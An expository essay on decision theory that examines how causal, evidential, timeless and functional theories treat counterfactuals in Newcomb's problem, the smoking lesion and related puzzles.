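In a comment under the post, Salamon explains that an agent of any of these designs must regard the variable it sets as uncorrelated with everything except that variable's effects. An agent that sets its innards therefore ignores any resemblance between its own circuitry and Clippy's, even if the same factory built both. Every choice of variable preserves some correlations and discards others, and the graph doesn't determine which ones a decision-maker should discard.

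### Timeless decision theory

The third design is timeless decision theory, which Salamon took from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky begins his argument for it in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) with an example of two pocket calculators.

Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987 at the same moment, so no signal can pass between them in time. You have inspected every transistor and know that both calculators work, but you haven't done the multiplication. A reliable source tells you that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and you give each a probability of 0.5.

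You expect the two calculators' displays to match even though you don't know what they will show. But in an ordinary causal graph, knowing the full state of both calculators should make the displays independent, as knowing the air pressure screens off the barometer needle from the storm. The probability that Mongolia shows 669186 while Neptune shows 669168 would then be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A ticket paying $100 if that happened would be worth $25, but Yudkowsky points out that you wouldn't pay ten cents for it.

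He fixes the graph by adding a variable for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. The variable represents the reasoner's ignorance of arithmetic, which remains after she has learned every relevant physical fact. He doesn't mean that a number acts on the displays.

Yudkowsky then treats a decision as the result of a calculation. In his example, Andy is a mind running on a computer. Experimenters copy him at 7 a.m., give the copy the recorded instructions that Andy will hear, and put the million in the opaque box only if the copy takes one box. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. He and his copy carry out the same computation, as the calculators do, so an observer predicting both needs a variable for that computation's output.

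An agent that follows timeless decision theory uses the same graph to make its own choice. For each possible output, it supposes that the computation it is running returns that output and works out the expected utility. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility. If the output is "one box", the copy took one box and Andy gets $1,000,000, and if it is "both boxes", the copy took both and Andy gets $1,000. So Andy takes one box. The copy doesn't have to be exact, as long as Andy thinks the Predictor's computation is likely enough to give the same answer as his.

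Yudkowsky accuses causal theorists of treating themselves as an exception. Bob, a follower of CDT, watches a thousand games and correctly infers what is in each player's box from what the player takes. When his own turn comes, he switches to a graph in which his act is no evidence about what is in the box. A causal theorist can reply that Bob was predicting what other players would find, and is now asking a different question, which is what his own choice would bring about. Someone who pushes down a barometer needle is also right to reason differently about the weather from someone who reads it.

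Yudkowsky also argues that a causal agent imagines a world it can already see is impossible. When Andy asks what he would get by taking one box, he imagines taking one box and finding it empty because his copy took two. But Andy and his copy run the same computation, which cannot have two outputs. Timeless agents also imagine impossible worlds, since their computation returns only one of the outputs they consider, but they don't yet know which of those worlds are impossible.

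This argument is weaker than it looks, because on Lewis's account the closest world where Andy chooses differently contains a small miracle in his hardware shortly before he acts. In that world, Andy's computer fails to carry out the computation properly, as a calculator might if a cosmic ray hit it, so no computation returns two results and arithmetic stays the same. The question is whether Andy should evaluate his options by imagining that his own reasoning breaks down.

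The idea of an abstract computation also drew complaints. One commenter under *Decision theory* compared "Platonic computation" to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. Two similar brains don't need an abstract computation to make them similar, the commenter argued, just as two similar plants don't need a Platonic plant, because we can compare them directly. Wei Dai answered that his own updateless theory used the idea and seemed to work, at least on simple problems. The commenter's harder objection was that no general method can determine whether two programs always give the same results, so an agent may be unable to find out where else "its" computation is running. Yudkowsky and others later built functional decision theory on the idea of abstract computations, and other researchers have tried to define "would" by what an agent can prove about its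 own program.

### Earlier disputes over the same conditionals

Philosophers had been arguing about the counterfactuals in Newcomb's problem for three decades before Salamon's posts. Gibbard and Harper published their formula in 1978. Hunter and Richter (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's paradox*, disputed Gibbard and Harper's claims about the truth and probability of those counterfactuals. They concluded that if their objections were right, the formula did not adequately represent rational choice. They cited Lewis's case against backtracking as an unpublished manuscript.

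A philosopher can attack the formula without recommending one box. A footnote in *The philosopher's paradox* lists Hunter and Richter among the critics of the causal case for two-boxing, and Horgan among the philosophers who favour one-boxing.

Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, defended one-boxing with an argument very close to Salamon's second reading. He accepted Lewis's view that speakers usually keep the past as it was but that some contexts call for backtracking, and argued that Newcomb's problem is one of them. On this reading, if Joe took one box, the being would have forecast it, and Joe would be rich.

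His reason is that, before choosing, the agent is almost certain that the forecast will match the act, and this confidence doesn't rest on any evidence about which act it will be. Horgan thought that the agent could therefore disregard the cases in which the forecast is wrong. People often know that two things match without knowing what they both are. For example, I can be confident that a good thermometer shows the temperature of a room I have never entered, because I know how well such thermometers work.

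Horgan later set out the dispute without counterfactuals, in terms of what the agent has the power to do.

- The one-boxer says that he has no power to make the forecast wrong. He can take one box and get $1,000,000, or take both and get $1,000.
- The two-boxer says that he has no power over what is in the box. If it is full, he can get $1,000,000 or $1,001,000. If it is empty, he can get nothing or $1,000.

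Both arguments end with "so choose the better outcome within your power", but they give opposite advice. The ambiguity that Salamon found in "would" also appears in "power", which suggests that careful rewording won't remove it. Horgan came to think that the debate ends in stalemate, because maximizing expected utility and avoiding dominated options are both part of practical rationality, and they conflict in Newcomb's problem. This goes further than Salamon's diagnosis. Someone who notices an ambiguous sentence can ask which meaning the speaker intended, but on Horgan's view an agent could fully understand both readings and still have no decisive reason to act on one rather than the other.

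### Defining the conditional by stipulation

A causal theorist might say that the ambiguity of English doesn't matter, because a theorist can define a technical conditional and use only that. Noonan considers this reply in *Two-boxing is irrational*. He doubts that Gibbard and Harper have described ordinary English correctly, since English counterfactuals often backtrack. An undecided agent in Newcomb's problem would also sound very odd saying "if I took one box, I would get nothing". But Noonan doesn't pursue this objection, because he thinks Gibbard and Harper can stipulate what their conditional means.

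Other causal theorists have done this openly. According to Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Brian Skyrms distrusted ordinary subjunctive conditionals because they are ambiguous. He used conditionals that by definition hold fixed everything except the agent's choice and what it causally influences. Theorists who work with causal graphs do the same.

Stipulation makes the causal formula precise, but it doesn't explain why a person who wants money should maximize the quantity the formula defines. Noonan argues that the person shouldn't. He relies on the principle that if an agent can state an aim only by saying what *would* have happened, the aim justifies an act only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it leads to an aim about what *will* happen.

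He gives the example of a man obsessed with doing better in any deal than his business rival would have done in his place. The man can make $900,000 easily, $2 million honestly with some effort, or $3 million dishonestly. He believes that his rival would have made $1 million, so for him, doing better than his rival means making more than $1 million, which rules out the easy deal.

Suppose someone has decided to take both boxes. He thinks the opaque box is empty and that he would have got nothing by taking it alone. He aims to get more than he would have got that way, so his plain aim is to get more than nothing. But given the evidence about the Predictor, he will also get more than nothing if he takes one box, so the plain aim gives him no reason to prefer two. A one-boxer, however, can say that he aims to get a million.

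The principle is hard to test on ordinary decisions. A driver who takes the shorter road can say that he wants to get home sooner than he would by the other road. He can also say that he wants to be home by six, which is more likely if he takes the shorter road. The two kinds of aim lead to different choices only when an act is evidence of something it doesn't cause, which is exactly when causal and evidential theorists disagree. A two-boxer can reject the principle as another way of saying that he ought to follow the evidence. Even so, the argument shows that he must defend his stipulated conditional as a guide to action.

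### One-boxers who use no counterfactuals

Evidential theorists use conditional probabilities, so they never imagine a world in which someone has altered Joe. Lewis, as quoted in *Two-boxing is irrational*, thought that one-boxers go by indicative conditionals ("if I take one box, I will be a millionaire") while two-boxers go by counterfactuals ("if I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand"). These differ in the same way as the two sentences about Oswald and Kennedy. If Lewis is right, the two sides rely on different kinds of sentence, both of which may be true, rather than on different readings of one sentence.

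Salamon can answer by using "would" in a broad sense, to cover whatever payoff an agent assigns to an option when comparing it with the others. Yudkowsky takes this approach, noting that the evidential and causal formulas differ only in the probabilities they assign to outcomes. Since both theories give the same account of what follows the act the agent actually performs, he concludes that they are "different prescriptions for visualizing counterfactuals".

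The diagnosis fits evidential theorists in this broad sense, but it is less informative, because any two rules that rank the options differently must assign them different payoffs. It is more informative about one-boxers such as Horgan and Yudkowsky, who accept that decisions depend on counterfactuals but dispute how to evaluate them.

Salamon's second reading also differs from evidential decision theory. Surgery on Joe's brain cuts the links between his brain and whatever shaped it, while conditioning on his act leaves every link in place. In Newcomb's problem this makes no difference, because nothing in Joe's history affects the money except through his brain. If something earlier in his life influenced both his brain and his payoff, the two methods could give different results, as they do for the barometer and the storm.

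### Accepting the other side's conditionals

John Martin Fischer held that people who agree about which counterfactuals are true can still disagree about how many boxes to take. If he is right, the dispute is not only about counterfactuals. In his view, a two-boxer can accept that the forecast would have been different if Joe had chosen differently (a backtracking conditional) and still rely on the dominance argument. *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* (Carlson 1998) calls Fischer's argument ingenious but rejects it.

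Fischer's position faces an obvious difficulty. Suppose the opaque box is empty. The dominance argument compares taking both boxes and getting $1,000 with taking one and getting nothing. But someone who accepts the backtracking conditional believes that if he took one box, the opaque box would have been full. He has to explain why he should care about an outcome that, by his own account, he would not get. He might say that a deliberating agent should consider only futures that continue the actual past. But then he is relying on a rule about which possibilities matter, and the conditionals he has accepted no longer affect his decision.

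Noonan's one-boxer makes the opposite concession. He grants that, on the non-backtracking reading, he would get another $1,000 if he took both boxes. He still takes one box, because he is nearly certain to get only $1,000 if he takes both. This position is easier to maintain than Fischer's, since the one-boxer can act on the conditional probability of getting the million instead.

So people can agree on whether a counterfactual is true and disagree about whether to act on it. The forum post *Why one-box?* similarly describes two-boxers as wanting to win as much as anyone does, but crediting a decision only with the winnings it causes. Salamon's wording allows for this. She says that people disagree about which alteration we *should* consider when working out what Joe should do, and that is a question about how to choose as well as about what words mean. On this reading, her argument survives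 the objection. It also leaves the main question open, because a philosopher who knows there are two alterations still needs a reason to prefer one.

### Is causal decision theory about causation?

Salamon assumes that causal decision theory is a theory about counterfactuals. Brian Hedden disagrees. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), he argues that you should evaluate an action by the outcomes that would be likely if you performed it, and that this rule differs from causal decision theory and improves on it.

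Hedden points out that an action can cause an outcome without making a difference to it. If two people press a doorbell at the same moment, each press may cause the ring, but the bell would have rung with only one of them. He also discusses actions that make a difference to a good outcome by constituting it, not by causing it. Paying back a loan on the day you promised doesn't cause you to keep the promise, because paying on that day *is* keeping it. Yet you wouldn't have kept the promise if you hadn't paid.

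Gallow replies that Hedden's rule is the most popular form of causal decision theory. Hedden prefers the formula that Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper used. Gallow finds counterfactuals in later versions of the theory too, and says that the versions differ mainly in how much they assume about counterfactuals.

Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper assume that there is always a fact about which outcome each act would have. As in the example of the untossed coin, there may be no such fact. Suppose a bet costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If you take it, you will lose either $99 or $100, but if there is no fact about how the coin would land, "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" both have probability zero. The formula then gives the bet a value of zero, the same as declining, so it permits you to accept a certain loss. Lewis avoids this by assuming only that there is a fact about what the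 *chances* would be. Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce allow that even the chances may be unsettled, though Joyce still calls decision-making "an essentially subjunctive endeavor".

Gallow's history supports Salamon's description of causal theorists. But counterfactuals alone don't lead to two-boxing. Two-boxers reach that answer because they hold fixed whatever the choice doesn't causally influence. If a theorist drops this restriction and accepts that Andy's copy would have chosen differently had Andy done so, Gibbard and Harper's formula recommends one box. Causation still matters to the theory because it determines which counterfactuals the theory uses.

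### Determinism and circularity

Determinism poses a problem for both of Salamon's readings. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, considers a person whose choice follows from deterministic laws and the initial state of the universe. It seems true that if she had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been violated. It also seems true that the initial state would have been the same. Standard theories of counterfactuals have to reject at least one of these claims, because the same laws and the same initial state lead to the same choice. Gallow proposes a theory that keeps both. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, explains the theory and says he isn't convinced.

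Both of Salamon's alterations break the laws of physics in Joe's brain, one after the scan and the other before it. So Joe's determinism supports neither. To avoid breaking any law, we would have to change the state of the universe all the way back to its beginning, and then much besides the forecast might be different.

Adam Elga has turned this into a challenge to causal decision theory. He asks for a single way of supposing an act, one that gives the intuitively right answer when an agent bets on what the laws of nature are and also recommends two boxes in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on those same laws. Elga argues that none can do both. If he is right, causal theorists can't get every answer they want by choosing their conditional carefully.

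Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, try to save the causal approach by separating the counterfactuals that are relevant to deliberation from the rest. They concede that an agent needs more than a list of true counterfactuals. According to *Decision, causality, and predetermination* (2023), whether you should follow EDT or CDT depends on whether you think that facts your act doesn't affect determine what you will do. On that account, step 2 of Salamon's argument matters to the choice itself, because an agent that believes itself to be deterministic may have reason to decide differently from one that doesn't.

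Chris Leong thinks the trouble comes from mixing two points of view. His *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation* separates the world as it is from a picture of it to which we have added counterfactuals. In the world as it is, Joe has one past, one future and only one thing he can do, so he has no real decision problem. He has options only in the picture with counterfactuals. We build that picture ourselves, and the actual outcome doesn't limit what we put in it. If the forecast is different in the picture where Joe takes one box, that is because we built it that way, not because Joe changed the past.

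This makes one-boxing seem less magical, but we still have to decide how to construct the counterfactual. In 2022, Leong offered a $1,000 prize for work on what he called the circular dependency of counterfactuals. The circularity arises when someone tries to justify one of Salamon's alterations by its usefulness. A designer might say that agents should use the second reading because they would then end up rich, but that claim is itself a counterfactual. Joe finds a million if we imagine changing his reasoning before the scan, and an empty box if we imagine changing it afterwards. The designer therefore has to choose a reading in order to show that it is the useful one.

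Experiments have the same problem. Yudkowsky suggests that a two-boxer try one box once, out of curiosity. He would find a million, since the Predictor would have foreseen his curiosity. Yudkowsky's causal theorist proposes a different test, in which some outside force that the Predictor doesn't know about presses the one-box button for the two-boxer, who would then get nothing. Each test gives the result its proposer expects, because the Predictor can foresee the change to Joe's choice in the first test but not in the second.

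## The smoking lesion as a test of each reading

Two-boxers accuse one-boxers of confusing a sign of good fortune with a cause of it. The smoking lesion is their standard example of that mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, credit the case to Brian Skyrms, who published it in 1980. In the example, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, so smokers get cancer much more often than non-smokers. The agent cannot detect or remove the lesion. She would enjoy smoking and has to decide whether to smoke.

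### The two calculations

Suppose smoking is worth 1,000 to her and cancer costs her 1,000,000. Of the people who smoke, 80% get cancer, and of those who don't, 20% do. EDT uses these conditional probabilities directly:

- V(smoking) = 1,000 − 0.8 × 1,000,000 = −799,000
- V(abstaining) = −0.2 × 1,000,000 = −200,000

An agent following plain EDT abstains. Under CDT, her probability of cancer is some number p that her choice does not affect:

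- U(smoking) = 1,000 − p × 1,000,000
- U(abstaining) = −p × 1,000,000

Smoking comes out ahead by 1,000 whatever p is, just as two-boxing did.

Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, derives a general condition for such cases. An agent following EDT takes the small pleasure only if its value, divided by the cost of the illness, is greater than the difference between the two conditional probabilities. Here the ratio is 0.001 and the difference is 0.6, so she would smoke only if smoking were worth more than 600,000. Because readers know that smoking causes cancer and find it hard to set that knowledge aside, Altair replaces the lesion with *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that lives mainly in cats. Infected rats lose their fear of cats, and some people have speculated that infected humans become fonder of them. Someone who believed this and followed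 EDT might avoid adoring cats so as not to learn that she was infected.

Few people defend abstaining. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) uses the smoking lesion as its running example partly because it is less controversial than Newcomb's problem. Yet abstainers are better off than smokers by 599,000 on average, and everyone can foresee this. A one-boxer who cites the average winnings of one-boxers must therefore explain why the same comparison gives no reason to abstain.

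### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells argued that EDT, properly applied, recommends smoking. His argument is called the tickle defence, after the urge (the "tickle") that an agent notices in herself before she acts. If the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them this urge, an agent who has noticed it already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking gives her no further evidence.

The percentages above come from an invented population of 1,600 people, half of whom have the lesion. Everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. The lesion usually produces the urge, but some people have one without the other.

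| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Abstainers | Abstainers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel the urge | 720 | 630 | 80 | 70 |
| Feel no urge | 80 | 10 | 720 | 90 |
| Everyone | 800 | 640 | 800 | 160 |

The bottom row gives the overall cancer rates, 0.8 for smokers and 0.2 for abstainers. But among people who feel the urge, the rate is 0.875 for both smokers (630 of 720) and abstainers (70 of 80). Among people who feel no urge, it is 0.125 for both groups.

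The derivation takes three steps. Write L for having the lesion, T for feeling the urge, S for smoking and C for cancer.

1. The lesion affects smoking only through the urge, so P(S | T and L) = P(S | T). By Bayes' theorem, P(L | T and S) = P(S | T and L) × P(L | T) / P(S | T), which reduces to P(L | T). Once she knows about her urge, smoking tells her nothing more about the lesion.
2. Smoking does not cause cancer, and the urge matters to cancer only as a sign of the lesion. It follows that P(C | T and S) = P(C | T).
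3. Both acts now carry the same probability of cancer. For an agent who feels the urge, V(smoking) = 1,000 − 875,000 = −874,000 and V(abstaining) = −875,000. She smokes.

The urge screens off smoking from cancer, as air pressure screened off the barometer needle from the storm.

Eells applied the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. If the agent's beliefs and desires explain both her choice and the forecast, and she knows what they are, then her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the opaque box, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. A one-boxer can therefore use the tickle defence only if it works for the lesion but fails in Newcomb's problem. It fails on Neal's description of the problem, because nothing the agent knows about herself changes her estimate of the Predictor's accuracy. An evidential theorist who accepts that description can smoke and still take one box.

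### When self-knowledge is not enough

The first step of the derivation fails if the lesion also influences smoking in a way the agent can't feel. Suppose it weakens people's resolve as they reach for the packet. Of the 700 people with both the lesion and the urge, 665 now smoke, while only 55 of the 100 with the urge alone do. Among people with the urge, 92% of the smokers, who still number 720, have the lesion, compared with 44% of the 80 who abstain. So even though the agent knows about her urge, smoking is still evidence that she has the lesion. By Altair's condition, a remaining difference of more than 0.001 is enough to make her abstain.

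The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several objections of this kind. David Lewis and John Pollock pointed out that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't choose by them, and a decision theory should advise those agents too. Paul Horwich added that an agent might know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce her choice. Eells answered with a version of the defence in which the agent revises her beliefs as she deliberates. Howard Sobel replied that even this version does not make EDT agree with CDT in every case, and that when EDT gives the right advice, it does so for the wrong reason.

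Other critics used mathematical models of deliberation to argue that introspection would not break the correlation. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger argues that introspection sometimes does break it, given a better understanding of rational deliberation, though he calls his proposal modest. He accepts that EDT and CDT may still disagree if the Predictor knows more about how the agent decides than she does.

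In some problems, perfect self-knowledge makes no difference. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay if she received a letter demanding $1,000. It sends the letter only if she either has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will refuse. The letter explains this rule.

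Once she has received the letter, paying means that she has no termites and refusing means that she has them, so under EDT she compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000 and pays. The correlation comes from the rule for sending letters, and no feeling she could notice in herself would screen it off. But paying doesn't remove any termites. If one house in ten has them, a homeowner who always refuses expects to lose $100,000, while one who always pays expects to lose $100,900, because she also pays $1,000 in the nine cases out of ten when her house is sound. The forum post *Smoking Lesion Steelman* points out that an agent using EDT to choose a policy before any letter arrives would refuse. The letter is therefore an objection to applying EDT after updating on the observation, and it doesn't apply to an updateless version of EDT.

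### Setting the action, the innards or the algorithm

Salamon's three designs don't split on the smoking lesion the way they did on Newcomb's problem. An agent that sets its **action** cuts the arrow from the urge to smoking. The lesion keeps its probability of 0.5, smoking is worth −499,000 and abstaining −500,000, so the agent smokes. An agent that sets the **output of its algorithm** gets the same two figures. Changing the output changes what the agent and anything else running that algorithm do, but it doesn't change the lesion, because the lesion was there before the agent began to reason and no computation of the agent's choice produced it.

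An agent that sets its **innards** may smoke or abstain, depending on what the designer counts as innards. If the lesion is in an artery and the innards are only the circuits that control movement, surgery on the circuits does not change the lesion, and the agent smokes. If the lesion is brain tissue within those circuits, imagining a different brain means imagining a different chance of cancer. An agent that then compares a typical smoker's brain with a typical abstainer's gets −799,000 and −200,000, the same figures as EDT, and abstains.

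Even then, the designer could list the possible innards in finer detail. The best setting on the longer list is the brain of a smoker without the lesion, who enjoys smoking and stays healthy. An agent that picked this setting would smoke because it had imagined itself without the lesion. Salamon's second reading, on which we change Joe's brain before the scan, has the same difficulty. It gives a clear answer in Newcomb's problem only because every brain that leads Joe to take one box also leads the being to put in the million.

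### Why the forecast moves with the choice

Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that nobody can consistently take one box and smoke. In both problems, something the agent's act does not affect has already settled whether she gets the large benefit, and she chooses whether to take a small one. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that EDT and CDT each model the two cases in the same way, apart from the names of the variables. "Predisposed to two-box" becomes "has the lesion", and "the box is empty" becomes "dies of cancer".

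Proponents of functional decision theory reject the analogy between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion because the Predictor forecasts the agent's choice by building an accurate model of her reasoning. When she supposes that her reasoning leads to a different conclusion, she should also suppose that an accurate model of it leads to that conclusion, as she would expect two working calculators to agree on any sum. The lesion contains no model of her reasoning, and it would be there and cause cancer just as often whatever she concluded. Under functional decision theory, an agent imagines changes in everything that depends on the output of her decision function and holds the rest fixed, so she takes one box and smokes.

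Causal theorists can also recognize a relevant difference between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky imagines offering an agent who follows CDT two binding promises. The first, made before the forecast, is to take only one box, and the second, made before any cancer develops, is never to smoke. She would accept the first, because it causes the Predictor to fill the box, and refuse the second, because it does nothing for her health. A two-boxer can still object that the promise would have been a cause of the forecast, while the agent's later choice is not. To answer this, the one-boxer has to defend the claim that a forecast can depend on a choice in a way that matters for deciding, without the choice causing it.

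### Can a reasoning agent have the lesion?

The lesion also has to influence an agent who chooses by calculating expected utility, and it is hard to say how. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that it determines which of two sets of preferences she has. Smoking is worth 1,000 to her if she has the lesion and −1 if she doesn't. She uses her preferences to calculate but doesn't know which set she has. An agent with the taste for smoking then rates smoking p × 1,000 higher than not smoking, where p is the probability she assigns to having the lesion, because her calculation controls what she does only if she has it.

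Eells complained that an agent so ignorant of her own desires was unrealistic. Yudkowsky and Soares agree and point out a worse problem. If everyone follows EDT and believes the statistics, nobody smokes, with or without the lesion, so the statistics are false. To keep them true, the agent must live among people who decide in some other way, and she must not know that she differs from them. Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

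Sjölander reaches a similar result by writing the case as a set of equations. In his model, what a follower of EDT or CDT does depends only on the theory and the person's beliefs about the world. The lesion can affect who smokes only if some people follow neither theory. He notes that a modeller could instead let the lesion affect which theory people follow or what they believe.

An evidential theorist shouldn't dismiss all figures about other people as irrelevant to her. Even if everyone on record as having fallen off a cliff had been drunk, a sober walker should keep away from the edge. She can tell that the correlation between falling and injury applies to her because she knows that falling, rather than drink, causes the injuries. Identifying which correlations apply takes causal knowledge, and some evidential theorists, including Richard Jeffrey, wanted a theory that could do without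 it.

The lesion is therefore a problem for EDT only in a narrow range of cases. If it works through a feeling, the tickle defence applies, and if it works through the agent's reasoning, the correlation may not survive once everyone reasons by EDT. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* looks for a consistent case between these two (to "steelman" an argument is to rebuild it in its strongest form). The paper starts from the conjecture that CDT and EDT would agree for an agent that could condition on everything that goes into its decision, and that CDT helps agents that can't do this by cutting the links that such knowledge would have screened off.

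In the post's example, half of a population of robots love smoking and gain 10 from it, while the other half lose 1 if they smoke. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether it smokes or not, and each robot values its own destruction at −100. Each robot uses its preferences in its calculations, but the part of it that forms beliefs can't inspect those preferences. All robots occasionally act at random.

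Suppose the robots follow EDT. If all the smoke-lovers smoked and the others didn't, smoking would be almost conclusive evidence that a robot would be destroyed, and the smoke-lovers would stop. If robots smoked only by accident, smoking would be no evidence at all, and the smoke-lovers would start. A reader of the post calculated that, at equilibrium in an evenly divided population, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as accidents alone would make them. At that rate, 60% of smokers are smoke-lovers, so a smoke-lover expects −60 + 10 = −50 from smoking and −50 from abstaining. The hunter destroys a smoke-lover whether or not it smokes, so by almost never smoking it only loses the 10. Robots following CDT would smoke. According to the post, choosing a policy in advance doesn't help, because the robot has no useful earlier standpoint from which it would know less.

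The post concedes that these robots are badly designed and that its conclusion may depend on their peculiar ignorance. Another reader used the same ignorance to argue against CDT, in a version where a smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking if the hunter destroys it afterwards, loses 90 if it survives, and gets 0 from abstaining. A smoke-lover following CDT gives each possibility a probability of one half, expects −40 from smoking and abstains. A smoke-lover following EDT reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so the hunter will certainly destroy it if it smokes. It therefore smokes and gains 10.

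That reader blames the way both kinds of robot calculate. A smoke-lover considers the possibility that it isn't one, but still uses a smoke-lover's preferences to value the outcome in that case. If it used the preferences it would have in each case, every robot in the original example would rate smoking 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 better than abstaining. Both kinds would then choose alike, smoking would no longer be a sign of which kind a robot is, and EDT would agree with CDT that they should smoke.

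## Newcomb's problem when the predictor's method is known

Functional decision theorists take one box because they suppose that the Predictor models the agent's reasoning. Nozick's description requires only that the Predictor is almost always right, which a being could manage by simulating someone's brain, looking up her school records, or knowing what most people do. Some writers therefore think that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree because they fill in the missing details differently. Salamon located the ambiguity in the word "would", but these writers locate it in the story, which suggests that a full description of the Predictor would end the argument.

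### Two senses of accuracy

Levi (1978) argued in *Newcomb's many problems*, first published in 1975, that the problem as stated has no determinate answer. According to Neal, Levi took "highly accurate" to mean only that the Predictor is right about most people. EDT's recommendation depends instead on how often the Predictor is right about people who take one box and how often it is right about people who take two. The Predictor described earlier, which forecasts two-boxing for everyone, meets Levi's standard of accuracy but provides no reason under EDT to take only one box.

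Stalnaker has said that he imagined a Predictor of this kind when he first heard the problem. He thought it obvious that almost everyone would take both boxes, so a Predictor could forecast two-boxing every time and be right about 90% of the time. He later admitted that he had been wrong about how people would choose. Neal answers Levi by requiring the Predictor to be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, so that its accuracy reflects its skill regardless of how many people make each choice. This supplies the detail Levi found missing, but causal and evidential theorists still disagree about the completed problem.

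### Two incompatible Bayes nets

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb’s paradox teach us?*, make a more ambitious claim. They argue that the two sides are playing different games and that nobody can play both at once. They state the games as Bayes nets, which split the joint probability of several variables into a probability for each variable given its parents. A Bayes net looks like a causal graph, but its arrows need not stand for causes. With two variables, the choice and the forecast, there are two ways to make the split:

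P(choice and forecast) = P(forecast | choice) × P(choice)

P(choice and forecast) = P(choice | forecast) × P(forecast)

Wolpert and Benford call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist. In Fearful's version of the game, the Predictor sets P(forecast | choice), which is its accuracy, and the player sets P(choice), so the player does best by taking one box. In Realist's version, the Predictor sets P(forecast) when it fills the box, and the player sets P(choice | forecast), which has to be the same for both forecasts because the player doesn't know which one the Predictor made. The player then does best by taking both boxes.

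Both lines hold for any joint distribution. The difficulty comes from assuming that each player can set the numbers freely, for example when the Predictor is 90% accurate.

1. The probability of a one-boxing forecast is 0.9 if the player takes one box and 0.1 if the player takes both.
2. Realist's choice has the same probability whatever the forecast, so the choice and the forecast are independent. The two probabilities in step 1 would then have to be equal.
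3. They aren't equal, so Realist can't choose one box with a probability of, say, one half. Only certainty of one choice or the other is possible, because one of the two conditional probabilities then never applies.
4. Even then, one-boxing for certain makes the probability of a one-boxing forecast 0.9, and two-boxing for certain makes it 0.1. Realist had assumed that the Predictor fixed this number on its own.

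The same steps work for any accuracy above one half, so Wolpert and Benford call the assumption that the Predictor is perfect a red herring. They also consider a player who can choose which game to play. With a perfect Predictor, Fearful's game guarantees a million, so the player should choose Realist's game only if the box is already more than 99.9% likely to be full. Above that probability, taking both boxes is worth more than a million on average.

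Neal objects that Realist's net makes the forecast independent of the choice and so leaves out the Predictor's skill, the defining feature of the problem. A causal theorist doesn't believe the two are independent. Like Stalnaker, she would bet that the forecast matches her choice, but Lewis's formula excludes that correlation from her calculation.

Neal is right that the proof doesn't show that a causal theorist contradicts herself. Realist's net resembles the causal graph with every arrow into the choice cut. A causal theorist uses the full graph to represent her beliefs and the cut one to compare her options, and the two can differ without inconsistency. Wolpert and Benford say their solution needs no account of causation or free will, but without one it gives no reason to prefer either net.

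Specifying how the Predictor reasons may not settle whether to one-box. In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) considers a player who believes that the Predictor applies Bayes' rule to all the player's data and perhaps to additional data. He proves that whether one-boxing is best depends on the player's prior about those additional data.

### A Predictor that someone could build today

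Many philosophers have treated the Predictor as science fiction. José Luis Bermúdez challenged anyone who thinks the problem matters to describe a case in full and explain why a rational person in it would have the required probabilities. Neal responds with a Predictor that uses only ordinary statistics.

This Predictor sorts people into categories. One category might contain people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. People in different categories differ on average in nearly everything, including how they play backgammon, and it would be a strange coincidence if they one-boxed at the same rate.

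One of Neal's examples divides 1,000 people into two categories. The first has 800 people, 40 of whom would take one box, and the second has 200, 110 of whom would. If the Predictor forecasts that each person will do what most people in their category would do, it correctly predicts 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%). To make the two rates equal, it has to randomize. If it forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the second category and for a random 13.9% of the first, it correctly predicts about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. This is well above the 50.05% accuracy at which EDT and CDT begin to recommend different choices.

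The figures for each category are hard to get, because people don't always do what they say they would in an imaginary case. Neal's Predictor therefore lies to a first round of players. It claims a certain accuracy, bribes other people to pose as satisfied past players, and records what the first-round players choose. If the results don't support the claimed accuracy, it tries again with a lower figure on new people. Once the claimed accuracy matches what the Predictor can achieve, later players can correctly believe the claim. Neal says the scheme needs someone with "ample funds and flexible ethical principles", but no new technology.

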